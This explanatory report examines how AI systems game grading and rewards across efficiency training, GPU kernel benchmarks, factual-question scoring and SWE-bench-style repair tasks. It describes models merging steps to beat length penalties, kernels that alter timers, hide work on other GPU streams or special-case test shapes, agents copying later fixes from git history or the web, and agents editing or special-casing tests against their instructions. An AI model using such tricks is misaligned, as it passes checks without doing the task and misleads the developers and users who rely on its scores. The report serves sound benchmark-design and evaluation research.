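r = 1 − 0.01 × (S − S*)

One training method rewards short responses only if the answer is correct. On MATH-500, it cut the average response of a 7-billion-parameter model from 4,053 to 1,353 tokens, while accuracy went from 91.8 to 92.0 per cent. On the 2024 AIME, it cut the length by 70 per cent, and accuracy fell from 53.3 to 50.0 per cent, a difference of one problem in 30.

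Models can game this formula too. After removing some steps, the model began to merge the remaining steps into longer paragraphs, which raised its reward without saving tokens. Wu and colleagues therefore stop training once total length stops falling.

They also tried penalizing tokens instead of paragraphs, and accuracy on MATH-500 was only 64.2 per cent. But this was probably an unfair test of token penalties, because the rate was 0.001 per token, so 1,000 extra tokens would cancel the whole reward for a right answer. If the same text filled 20 paragraphs, the paragraph penalty would be only 0.2.

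Results for two other methods that penalize tokens suggest that the strength of the penalty matters at least as much as the unit penalized. TrainEfficient reduced the average MATH-500 response to 2,403 tokens and kept accuracy at 91.6 per cent. O1-Pruner reduced it to 993 tokens, and accuracy fell to 76.4 per cent. O1-Pruner also halved accuracy on the AIME, from 53.3 to 26.7 per cent, but lowered it by only about five points on GSM8K's school problems. Harder problems evidently require much of the reasoning that a model can omit on easier ones.

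### How kernel benchmarks measure speed

Benchmarks for fast code reward efficiency more directly, because they test speed. Many involve kernels, the low-level programs that carry out calculations on graphics processors (GPUs). Most AI models run on GPUs, so a faster kernel can make a model cheaper to train and use.

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains 250 tasks, ranging from single operations to whole neural networks. For each task, the system receives a working program written in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and must write a faster replacement. The grader runs both programs on five random inputs and compares the outputs. It then times both repeatedly and divides the original's time by the replacement's to get the speed-up.

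The benchmark's main score, fast_p, is the share of tasks on which the replacement is correct and its speed-up exceeds p:

fast_p = (1/N) × Σ 1[correct and speed-up > p]

If the original takes 10 milliseconds and a correct replacement takes 4, the speed-up is 2.5, so the task counts towards fast_1 and fast_2 but not fast_3. A program with the wrong output gets no credit, however fast it is. When the benchmark appeared in February 2025, the best models beat PyTorch on fewer than 20 per cent of the tasks.

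A high speed-up is meaningful only if the timer covers all the work, the test inputs would expose a wrong program, and the original program is a reasonable baseline. Each of these conditions has since failed, and systems have obtained high scores as a result.

### Speed-ups without faster computation

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system it said could make PyTorch programs 10 to 100 times as fast. Outsiders could not verify the speed-ups. Within days the company acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that, in some cases, "allowed it to avoid checking for correctness", according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), a news report updated with the company's statement.

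The company's researchers later examined the benchmark itself. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a revised system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13. The average fell to 1.49 when they excluded the nearly 90 tasks they considered flawed.

The two examples they give of exploiting kernels differ a lot from the memory exploit. One task required a convolution, which takes a lot of computation, followed by several other operations. One of these, softmax, turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. But an earlier step had averaged the results into a single number, and the softmax of a single number is always 1. The system wrote 1 into the program, so the output no longer depended on the convolution, and the measured speed-up was 124 times. The output was correct because the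 task's design made the convolution, its most computationally intensive step, irrelevant.

The other task multiplied a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal. The PyTorch original did this inefficiently, and the replacement ran 51 times as fast by multiplying each row by the matching diagonal entry. The speedup was real, but any competent programmer could have made the same improvement.

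Agents have also exploited timed tasks outside KernelBench. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model had engaged in reward hacking in about 30 per cent of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks. That figure is not the rate for timed tasks alone, because RE-Bench also has tasks without a time score. In *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, an outside researcher attempted a replication, focusing on the task that seemed easiest to exploit. In that task, the agent has to make a script for training a language model run faster while preserving the resulting model. It could meet both conditions without speeding up the training by finding a way to supply a finished model instead.

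*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) reports how often agents used particular exploits on a newer kernel benchmark. It rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5 per cent of the total. These were the four most common reasons:

| Exploit | How it lowers the measured time | Submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | The program calculates with less exact numbers, then converts the result back | 259 |
| Altered timer | The program replaces the function that measures time | 134 |
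| Hidden work | The program runs the calculation where the timer does not look | 100 |
| Stored output | The program saves results during the correctness check and returns them when timed | 67 |

The third exploit uses GPU streams, which are separate queues of work. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) describes a program that puts the calculation on a second stream and returns immediately. A timer that waits only for the first stream records little more than the time needed to start the calculation. The correctness check runs later, when the second stream may have finished, so the output can still pass.

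Unlike the other three, using lower precision actually makes the calculation faster. It is a violation only if the task requires the original precision.

### What the 2026 benchmarks changed

Newer benchmarks separate the timer from the code it measures. *RealisticTritonBench* runs the timer and the accuracy check in separate processes that the generated kernel cannot reach, and tests each kernel inside the full software framework that would use it. *CANN Bench* (2026), for Huawei's Ascend chips, requires a program to produce its full output before the grader accepts a result, and rejects any run in which the timing tools may have changed.

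A secure timer does not help if the inputs are too easy. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel that GPT-5.5 wrote for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. KernelBench draws its test inputs from between 0 and 1, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. GPT-5.5's program checked whether the input had the exact dimensions used in the test. If it did, the program returned the input without doing any calculation. Otherwise, it ran a proper kernel. The program passed the correctness check with a 374-fold speed-up, the highest in the benchmark.

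Zhang and colleagues added three hidden versions of each test, with the inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 or −1. The negative inputs exposed the ReLU program. The researchers kept the dimensions the same, because different dimensions would have triggered the proper kernel, not the shortcut.

Zhang and colleagues also made the comparison with PyTorch fairer. Recent NVIDIA chips have a faster mode for multiplying matrices at slightly lower precision, which PyTorch users can turn on with one line of code. KernelBench had left it off for the original programs, so a replacement could seem faster just by using it. Zhang and colleagues turned the mode on for the original programs too. *SOL-ExecBench* instead rejects programs that lower the precision.

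With both changes, GPT-5.5's average speed-up fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its correct kernels were on average slower than PyTorch. None of the seven models averaged above 1 at any difficulty level.

Most of the drop came from the fairer comparison. On the 97 usable tasks that combined several operations, the comparison lowered GPT-5.5's average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests lowered it only a little further, to 0.85. The hidden tests mattered more for single operations such as ReLU, where they lowered the average from 1.37 to 1.17 before the fairer comparison lowered it to 0.90.

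The models may be able to write fast kernels despite the low averages. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test in a number format for which PyTorch uses the fast hardware by default, GPT-5.5 averaged 1.63 on the combined operations.

Even hidden tests cannot detect that a program skipped the computation if the correct answer is the same for every input. Zhang and colleagues excluded three KernelBench tasks because the correct output was always zero. In one, a step subtracted the average from a group of numbers and a later step averaged the result. A program that immediately returned zeros would be correct and could show a 30- to 200-fold speed-up.

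*Omokage* (2026), a study of agents that write GPU code for scientific computing, found a similar problem in its own inputs. One task was to find the shortest distance between every pair of points in a network. The random network had enough zero-length links to connect all the points, so every answer was zero. Four models exploited this and exceeded the study's performance bound by factors of 24 to 78. After the researchers switched to measured delays between computers on the internet, no solution to this task exceeded the bound.

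Another *Omokage* task shows how hard it can be to define a shortcut. The task was to provide a method of solving equations that works on general matrices, but all the test matrices had a special property, which the instructions mentioned. Five models switched to a method that is fast on such matrices and slow or unreliable on others. The researchers recorded this as reward hacking and changed the matrices, though a programmer could reasonably have taken the instructions as permission to use the property.

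These loopholes also affect training. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) notes that a model can copy the original program, pass the correctness check and earn some reward at a speed-up of about 1.0. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six tricks that appeared in reinforcement learning. In one, the model wrote a kernel, ran it and ignored its result. In another, it passed the original program's output through a new kernel that only copied it. Both programs satisfy a rule that the answer must contain a custom kernel, but the kernel does no useful work.

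### When efficiency removes waste and when it removes checking

GPT-5.5 wrote two kernels for KernelBench that show the difference. One calculated GELU, a function common in neural networks. The PyTorch original reads and writes the data in seven separate operations, and GPT-5.5 combined them into one, which removed unnecessary reads and writes. Its program ran 8.5 times as fast and gave correct results on all four sets of inputs. Zhang and colleagues call this a genuine optimization. However, the speedup was large partly because the original was inefficient, and Lange and colleagues had excluded the same task for that inefficiency.

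The other kernel needed the variance of a set of numbers. The careful method finds the average first, then goes through the numbers again to measure how far each lies from it. GPT-5.5 saved the second pass with the formula

variance = average of the squares − square of the average

The two methods give the same result in exact arithmetic. On a computer, the formula can subtract two large and nearly equal numbers, which leaves mostly rounding error. The kernel's error was below 0.0001 on the standard inputs, but reached 0.236 when Zhang and colleagues tripled them. The standard test rewarded skipping the second pass just as it rewarded the saving on GELU, because none of its inputs needed that pass.

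KernelBench gives no credit for speed when the output is wrong, and the group comparison gives no bonus for a short wrong answer. These rules stop a system from gaining speed by making errors that the test detects, but they don't stop it from dropping a check that is useful mostly outside the test.

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and a model spends 500 tokens checking each answer, which corrects 2 per cent of its answers. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, checking loses 0.05 per answer in penalties and gains 0.02 from corrections, so training discourages it. If the developer adds harder problems on which checking corrects 10 per cent of answers, training on those problems favours it. Training would also favour checking on the original problems if the penalty were 0.00002 per token, because the loss would then be only 0.01. The right penalty depends on how much a mistake costs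 the user compared with 500 tokens of computing. If the penalty reflects that comparison and the training problems resemble those the model will meet in use, the checks that training removes are mostly wasteful.

Step Pruner may have removed some checking of this kind. Wu and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 to classify the sentences in the model's solutions before and after training, and the share devoted to verification and self-correction fell. Accuracy on MATH-500 did not fall, so the model apparently didn't need those checks on these problems. A developer who wanted to use Step Pruner on work where mistakes are rarer or more serious would have to test it again on that work.

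Tests with realistic inputs still miss some errors. *Omokage*'s researchers looked for bugs in 67 solutions that had passed its tests and rejected 28 of them, 14 for wrong outputs and 14 for engineering errors.

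## Factual questions that reward guessing over admitting ignorance

Before answering a factual question, a careful person judges whether they know the answer. Most benchmarks give no credit for this step. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is one reason models still hallucinate, that is, confidently state plausible falsehoods. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

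### Why guessing pays

The usual scoring rule gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns zero.

The second premise is that p is always above zero. This follows from the proof's assumption that there is a finite list of plausible answers, at least one of which is right. Their probabilities of being right add up to at least 1, so at least one must be above zero, and abstaining is therefore never the best policy.

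The third premise is that developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and finished models, and so tend to keep models that guess. The 2025 paper did not test this empirical claim. Vempala described the work as "entirely theoretical" in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

The proof also doesn't establish how much a model gains by guessing. A blind guess earns 0.25 points on average on a four-option question, but only about 0.003 on a question about someone's birthday. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) likewise finds the argument stronger for multiple-choice tests, because guessing on an open question helps only if the model has some information about the answer. The incentive to invent a birthday at random is therefore weak, and even a tiny penalty for longer answers could cancel it.

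### A penalty that sets the threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose that a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points, where t is a chosen level of confidence. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive only when p, the model's chance of being right, exceeds the threshold t. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty as 2, which does not fit its formula.) A model that is 60 per cent sure would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it should abstain. Under the usual rule, which does not penalize wrong answers, it would average 0.6 points by answering.

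Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, used in India's JEE entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Unlike most earlier work on hallucination, the proposal would state the confidence threshold for answering in each question, so one model could do well at every threshold by adjusting how often it abstains. Kalai and colleagues also want to add the rule to the leading benchmarks, because they doubt that a few separate hallucination tests can outweigh the many that reward guessing.

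### Two models with similar accuracy

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, the software test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions give 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some factual errors, so an honest "I don't know" could score lower than a partly invented answer.

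OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24 per cent correctly and 75 per cent wrongly, and abstained on 1 per cent. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent wrongly, and abstained on 52 per cent. o4-mini is slightly more accurate, but a penalty of only 0.05 points per wrong answer would put GPT-5-thinking-mini ahead. OpenAI released the newer model despite its lower accuracy on this test, which shows that developers can resist the incentive to guess.

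Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a revised version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in *Nature* in April 2026. They repeated the comparison with and without an instruction telling the model that only right answers would earn credit, so it should guess if unsure.

| Prompt | Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
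| Question alone | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| With instruction to guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| With instruction to guess | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

With the instruction, GPT-5-mini came out ahead, so its lower accuracy on the plain questions came from its reluctance to guess, not a lack of knowledge.

The researchers also tested whether the scoring rule would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered every SimpleQA question twice, and abstained if they judged the two answers inconsistent. On the plain questions, this reduced errors but lowered the accuracy of all four models. Grok 4's accuracy, for example, fell from 49 to 36 per cent. When the question stated a rule equivalent to a one-point penalty, the safeguard raised all four scores. GPT-5's average, for instance, rose from 0.18 to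 0.30 points per question.

The safeguard also improved accuracy when the models were told to guess, but the researchers used a different version for that condition, which chose the better of the two answers and never abstained. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have scored higher by abstaining every time.

### Leaderboards that subtract points

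Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, introduced a benchmark with a penalty in November 2025. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The score is

100 × (right − wrong)/(all questions)

A wrong answer therefore loses one point, which makes the threshold 50 per cent. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39 per cent. But of the questions GPT-5 did not get right, it answered 81 per cent wrongly and abstained or gave a partly correct answer on the rest, so its score was about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus came first, with an accuracy of 36 per cent and a score of 4.8. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, which is the score a model would get by always abstaining.

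Knowing more facts still helps under this rule. Gemini 3 Pro soon took first place with 13 points, mainly because its accuracy was 14 percentage points higher than Grok 4's, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79 per cent. These figures imply that it answered about 12 per cent of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of those it did not get right. A model that knows enough can thus rank first even if it seldom admits ignorance. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model does not get right. A low rate is not sufficient evidence of quality, since LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third lowest.

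Artificial Analysis also publishes an overall index of model intelligence, in which accuracy on this benchmark counts for 10 per cent and avoiding hallucination for 5 per cent. The two parts can conflict. Suppose a model gets 79 questions in 100 right and 12 wrong, and abstains on 9. If it correctly answered one of those 9, its accuracy would rise to 80 per cent, but its hallucination rate (the share of the questions it didn't get right that it answered wrongly) would also rise, from 12/21 to 12/20. The benchmark's contribution to the model's index score would fall slightly, from 10.04 to 10.00 points.

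Small penalties for wrong answers may hardly affect how models rank. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tested 31 models on three multiple-choice benchmarks under six alternatives to plain accuracy. One deducted 1/(n − 1) points for a wrong answer to a question with n options, so that a blind guess earned nothing on average. This produced nearly the same ranking as accuracy. With four options, answering is better on average than abstaining whenever a model has more than a 25 per cent chance of being right, so it loses little by answering almost everything. Rankings changed more when models had to eliminate wrong options or could try again after a mistake.

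### Training with the penalty

Telling a model about a penalty does not always change its behaviour. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave 11 leading models questions in school mathematics, medicine and graduate science, with stated penalties of up to 100 points. The models typically abstained less than 1 per cent of the time and got more than 10 per cent of the answers wrong. By contrast, Kalai and colleagues found that models nearly always abstained more on SimpleQA as the threshold rose. The questions may explain the difference, since a model can usually work out some answer to a mathematics problem but may have no basis for answering when asked for an obscure date.

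Mohamadi and colleagues then used the penalty in reinforcement learning. They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on logic puzzles in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth. A right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0 and a wrong answer lost λ points. With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15 per cent of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of 1, it abstained on about 10 per cent of the easier puzzles and 60 per cent of the harder ones, and fewer than 2 per cent of its answers were wrong.

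A second experiment trained a 4-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. A penalty of 1 reduced wrong answers from 11.4 to 6.25 per cent and lowered right answers by only about one percentage point. A penalty of 10 reduced wrong answers to 2.75 per cent, but the model then abstained on a third of the problems. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that moderate direct rewards for abstention reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

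Heavier penalties can make a model stop answering, as happened on the logic puzzles with a penalty of 20. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can happen even when some answers would still earn points. If p now stands for the probability that the model answers at all, training's push on the log-odds of answering contains the factor p(1 − p), as it did for map reading, so it fades as answers become rare. Developers usually also penalize departures from the original model, which should pull the model back towards answering, but this pull contains the same factor and fades too.

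If answering everything loses points on average, the model can drift towards refusing every question, including those it could get right, because the same part of the model influences the decision to answer all of them. As it refuses more, the average reward rises from below zero towards zero, so the training appears to be working. In one experiment, a model with 1.5 billion parameters took at most ten training steps to stop answering questions it could still solve.

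GRPO, the training algorithm that compares attempts within a group, can also cancel the effect of the penalty's size. Suppose seven of eight attempts abstain and one answers. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a right answer has an advantage of +2.65 and a wrong one −2.65, whether the penalty is 1 point or 100. When answers are this rare, training reinforces answering whenever the model is more than 50 per cent sure. The model that was 60 per cent sure would then learn to answer, even though it loses an average of 0.6 points by doing so under the 3-point penalty.

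Che and colleagues recommend training the model to answer every question and report a confidence c between 0 and 1. The model earns one reward for a right answer and a second reward of 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second reward is highest on average when c equals the chance that the answer is right. The developer applies a confidence threshold only when the model is in use, withholding answers whose c is below it. In their experiments, this method increased the number of questions answered, the accuracy and the reliability of the reported confidence.

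### What scoring cannot fix

A scoring rule can reward a model for recognizing its ignorance only if the model has some way to recognize it. The SimpleQA results suggest that GPT-5-mini could identify many of the questions it was likely to get wrong. On the plain questions, it was right on 43 per cent of those it chose to answer. When told to guess, it answered about 62 more questions in every 100 and got about 6 more right, a success rate of roughly 9 per cent on the additional answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) therefore seems to go too far in arguing that models lack mechanisms for estimating what they do not know.

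That ability can fail on unfamiliar questions. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* cites the example of an altered riddle about a surgeon, to which models gave absurd answers based on the well-known original. A model that misses the change may be very confident, so even a heavy penalty would not make it abstain.

Some causes of false statements arise before any grading. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a model's hallucination rate just after pretraining is at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in its training data. If a fifth of the birthdays appear once, the model should invent at least about a fifth of the birthdays it gives. Other errors come from how a model represents text. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably in part because it processes chunks of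 words instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out in its reasoning, counted correctly.

Users may also prefer an answer to an admission of ignorance. GPT-5-mini's additional guesses on SimpleQA included nearly ten wrong answers for each right one. Someone who can check a date in seconds might still want these guesses, but someone relying on a medical answer probably would not. Kalai and colleagues accept that the right penalty depends on the use, and they propose stating a threshold partly because developers are unlikely to agree on a single value.

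Stating the threshold makes the test easier to game. A model could learn to abstain only when a prompt mentions a penalty, and keep guessing in ordinary conversations, where users rarely state one. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that questions without a stated rule are closer to real use. Testing models on both kinds of question would reveal this difference if the graders also penalized wrong answers to questions without a stated rule.

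## Software repair graded by test suites

A grader can run a repaired program to see whether it now works, so software seems well suited to outcome grading. SWE-bench, released in 2023, made this kind of grading the standard way to test coding agents. But its tests check only part of what makes a repair good, and systems have found ways to pass them without working out the repair themselves.

### From a bug report to a graded task

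An open-source project keeps its code and a record of past changes in a repository. When a user reports a bug, someone may propose a fix in a pull request, and a maintainer, one of the people who run the project, decides whether to merge it. SWE-bench consists of 2,294 such reports and fixes from 12 projects. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, counts 850 from Django, a framework for building websites.

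For each task, the benchmark restores the repository to the version before the fix and gives the system the text of the bug report. The system edits the code, and the grader then runs two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The other already passes and should still pass after the edit, to catch edits that break something else. The system sees neither set and gets credit only if every test passes.

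According to one bug report, Django accepted usernames ending in a line break. Django has two rules for valid usernames, one for plain English characters and one for international ones. Both ended with "$", which in Python matches the end of a text but also the point just before a final line break. The human fix replaced each "$" with "\Z", which matches only the very end.

SWE-bench has two well-known successors. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. SWE-Bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, has longer tasks, and 731 of them are public.

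### What a maintainer expects

A maintainer reviewing the username fix would check more than whether the reported case now works. A good repair fixes the cause of the bug and any instances of the same mistake elsewhere in the code. It uses the project's existing functions, follows its conventions and leaves unrelated code alone. It usually comes with a new test that would catch the bug if it returned.

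SWE-bench's grader can catch a system that corrects only one of the two username rules if a test covers the other. But it gives no credit for writing a new test or for code that other people can maintain.

### Wrong patches that pass

The simplest way to pass without a correct repair is to submit a wrong or incomplete patch that the tests fail to catch. The best estimate of how many tasks allow this comes from OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a July 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter examined the 731 public tasks, including models' attempts at them, and flagged 286 as possibly faulty. Five engineers then reviewed each flagged task. For about 69 tasks, or 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, the problem the engineers chose most often was that the tests covered too little of the requested feature. A parallel review by AI agents, with a researcher making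 the final judgement, found this problem in 4.1 per cent. The two reviews differed more on this flaw than on any other.

These figures are shares of tasks, and the share of unearned passes could be higher or lower. It could be lower because a system may write a complete fix even when a partial one would pass the tests. But the reviewers did not examine the 445 tasks that the filter skipped, and some of those may also have weak tests, which would raise the share.

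### Fixes that a model remembers

SWE-bench's bug reports and fixes are public, and many developers train models on public code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new option called "edit_only", which the bug report did not clearly specify. GPT-5.2's chain of thought included the detail that Django had added an option of that name around version 4.1. The model may have learned this from Django's release notes, without being trained on the benchmark.

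OpenAI then tested three models from different developers for contamination. It gave GPT-5 each task with its fix and tests, and allowed it 15 turns to prompt the three models for details. All three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the report for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given only the ID of the username task, supplied the new rule with its "\Z". Another model checked the strongest examples for leaks, because GPT-5 had the answers and might have revealed them in its prompts.

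The experiment shows that the models had seen some of the material, but OpenAI did not publish the number of affected tasks or estimate their effect on scores. As a rough indication of scale, the 31 nearly impossible tasks would account for 6.2 points of GPT-5.2's score if it solved all of them from memory.

### The fix on the agent's own disk

An agent may also find the fix among the files it receives. Projects record their changes with a program called git. If a benchmark's makers copy a repository as it stands today and then switch it to an earlier version, the later changes, including the fix, remain in the copy unless someone deletes them.

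*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes how this affected Poolside, a company that develops coding models. One Monday, their team found that Laguna M.1, a model in reinforcement learning, had a SWE-Bench Pro score 20 per cent higher than before the weekend. The new score of about 64 per cent would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. The team suspected reward hacking because no other benchmark showed a similar jump.

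The tasks still included their git history, where an agent could find later fixes. In one run, the agent had to correct how Ansible, a tool for managing computers, handles its settings. It searched the whole history for a relevant function name and found a later change that fixed the problem. It then displayed that change in full, commenting, "This is exactly what we need!"

Adams and colleagues do not say whether the model's training tasks had the same leftover history. If the tasks did, training would have directly rewarded searching that history, and we would expect a sudden jump in the score once enough attempts included the search. Comparing benchmarks exposed the problem because a real gain in programming skill should have raised other scores too. The comparison would have been less useful if the other benchmarks had shared the leak. The team did find the same weakness in Multi-SWE-bench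 and, to varying degrees, in two others.

Deleting the later history prevented this, but the team found that agents also looked for fixes online. In one run, an agent tried to download the recent part of Django's history from GitHub. The team considered blocking GitHub, but the benchmarks needed it to install software, and programmers have good reasons to read other projects' code there. When the team did block it, agents tried web archives and the services that distribute finished software packages, though some of these attempts failed.

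It was not always clear what counted as cheating. For a graphics task in another benchmark, an agent found a well-known program that solved a similar problem and used it as inspiration. Adams and colleagues point out that relating a new problem to a solved one is an important engineering skill. For SWE-Bench Pro, they added an instruction not to use online solutions or copy from elsewhere in the git project, which made reward hacking less common but did not end it.

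### Tests that reject correct work

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 because of contamination and because many of the tests rejected correct solutions. The company had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 (59.4 per cent).

In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One bug report said that a tool for drawing diagrams of code ignored type hints, which are notes on what kind of data a function takes. The tests tried to import a function called "get_annotation", a name not given in the report, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests covered work that the task description left out. For example, a fix to a mathematics library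 had dealt with three separate reports, but the task described only the last. Models often fixed that problem but failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI chose problems that o3 often failed, so the 59.4 per cent does not apply to the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 problems were all sound, 16.4 per cent of the benchmark would be flawed. A model that solved everything except the 82 flawed problems would score 83.6 per cent, and the best score was already 80.9. The audit could also reveal little about weak tests, because o3 would probably have passed problems with weak tests consistently, which would have kept them out of the audit.

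Wrongly failing some solutions does not offset wrongly passing others. A test that requires the name "get_annotation" fails a programmer who solves the problem independently but passes a model that remembers the original fix. Strict tests therefore increase the advantage of models whose training data included the fix.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after its July audit, in which it estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken. The most common causes were tests that were too strict or covered too little, and instructions that were vague or misleading. Leading models' scores had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. To reach 80.3 per cent, a model that passed every sound task would also have had to pass about a third of the broken ones. Weak tests make some broken tasks easy to pass, and a model might pass others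 by remembering the fix or guessing what the tests required.

### Would a maintainer merge it?

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) directly compares the tests with human judgement. METR asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches that five models had written for 95 of the benchmark's problems. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, without knowing which patches came from people.

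The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the human fixes, although the projects had merged all of them at the time. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with a merge rate of 34 per cent would get an adjusted rate of 50 per cent. On average, the adjusted rate was 24.2 points below the test score, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment. The published counts imply that the maintainers would have merged a little under 40 per cent of the passing patches.

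Some of the rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's standards. Others broke unrelated code or did not solve the reported problem, failures the tests should have caught. METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, because nobody had asked the models to write any. The merge rate might have been even lower under normal standards.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after review, and better instructions might have prevented many of the faults. The newest model tested was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025, so the measured gap may be out of date.

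Models can improve in ways that a benchmark leaves out. The main improvement from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was in code quality, which SWE-bench's tests don't measure. Developers presumably had other reasons to improve it, such as the needs of customers who read the code. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Claude models, even though its test score was similar.

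METR also found less evidence than OpenAI that the tests rejected good work. Its maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches for 27 problems and found a valid patch for only one problem. OpenAI's engineers judged whether the tests could reject a correct solution, while METR's maintainers judged whether the tests had rejected a patch they would merge. A patch can fail an unfair test and still be wrong for another reason. METR's sample was also small.

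### Tests that contradict the instructions

SWE-bench hides its tests, but in practice agents can usually read a project's tests and often edit them. *ImpossibleBench* (October 2025) measures what agents do when they can see the tests but can pass them only by violating the instructions. It takes tests from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming exercises, and uses a language model to alter them so that they contradict the instructions. For instance, the instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to report that 7 is not prime.

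The altered tasks come in two versions. The "one-off" version changes one expected result. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds another that requires a different result for the same input. To check the altered SWE-bench tests, the researchers ran them on the original human fix and on the unrepaired code, and discarded any test that either one passed.

GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 per cent of the conflicting ones, although its instructions were to stop and report any faulty test. Bug reports are often vague, so in some of the one-off tasks the model may have mistaken an odd expected result for a clarification. That is much less plausible for the conflicting tasks, where no consistent program can satisfy both tests.

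Some models passed by editing the tests, which the instructions forbade. Others wrote code that recognised the test and returned the expected result, or that counted how often the test had called a function and changed the result accordingly. A model could also return an object that evaluated as equal to anything compared with it. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI models used a wider range of methods.

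Stricter instructions reduced cheating much more on short exercises than on longer tasks. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench exercises, GPT-5 cheated 92 per cent of the time under loose instructions, but 1 per cent of the time when the researchers told it to stop and explain any flawed test. On the conflicting version of the longer SWE-bench tasks, stricter instructions lowered its rate from 66 to 54 per cent.

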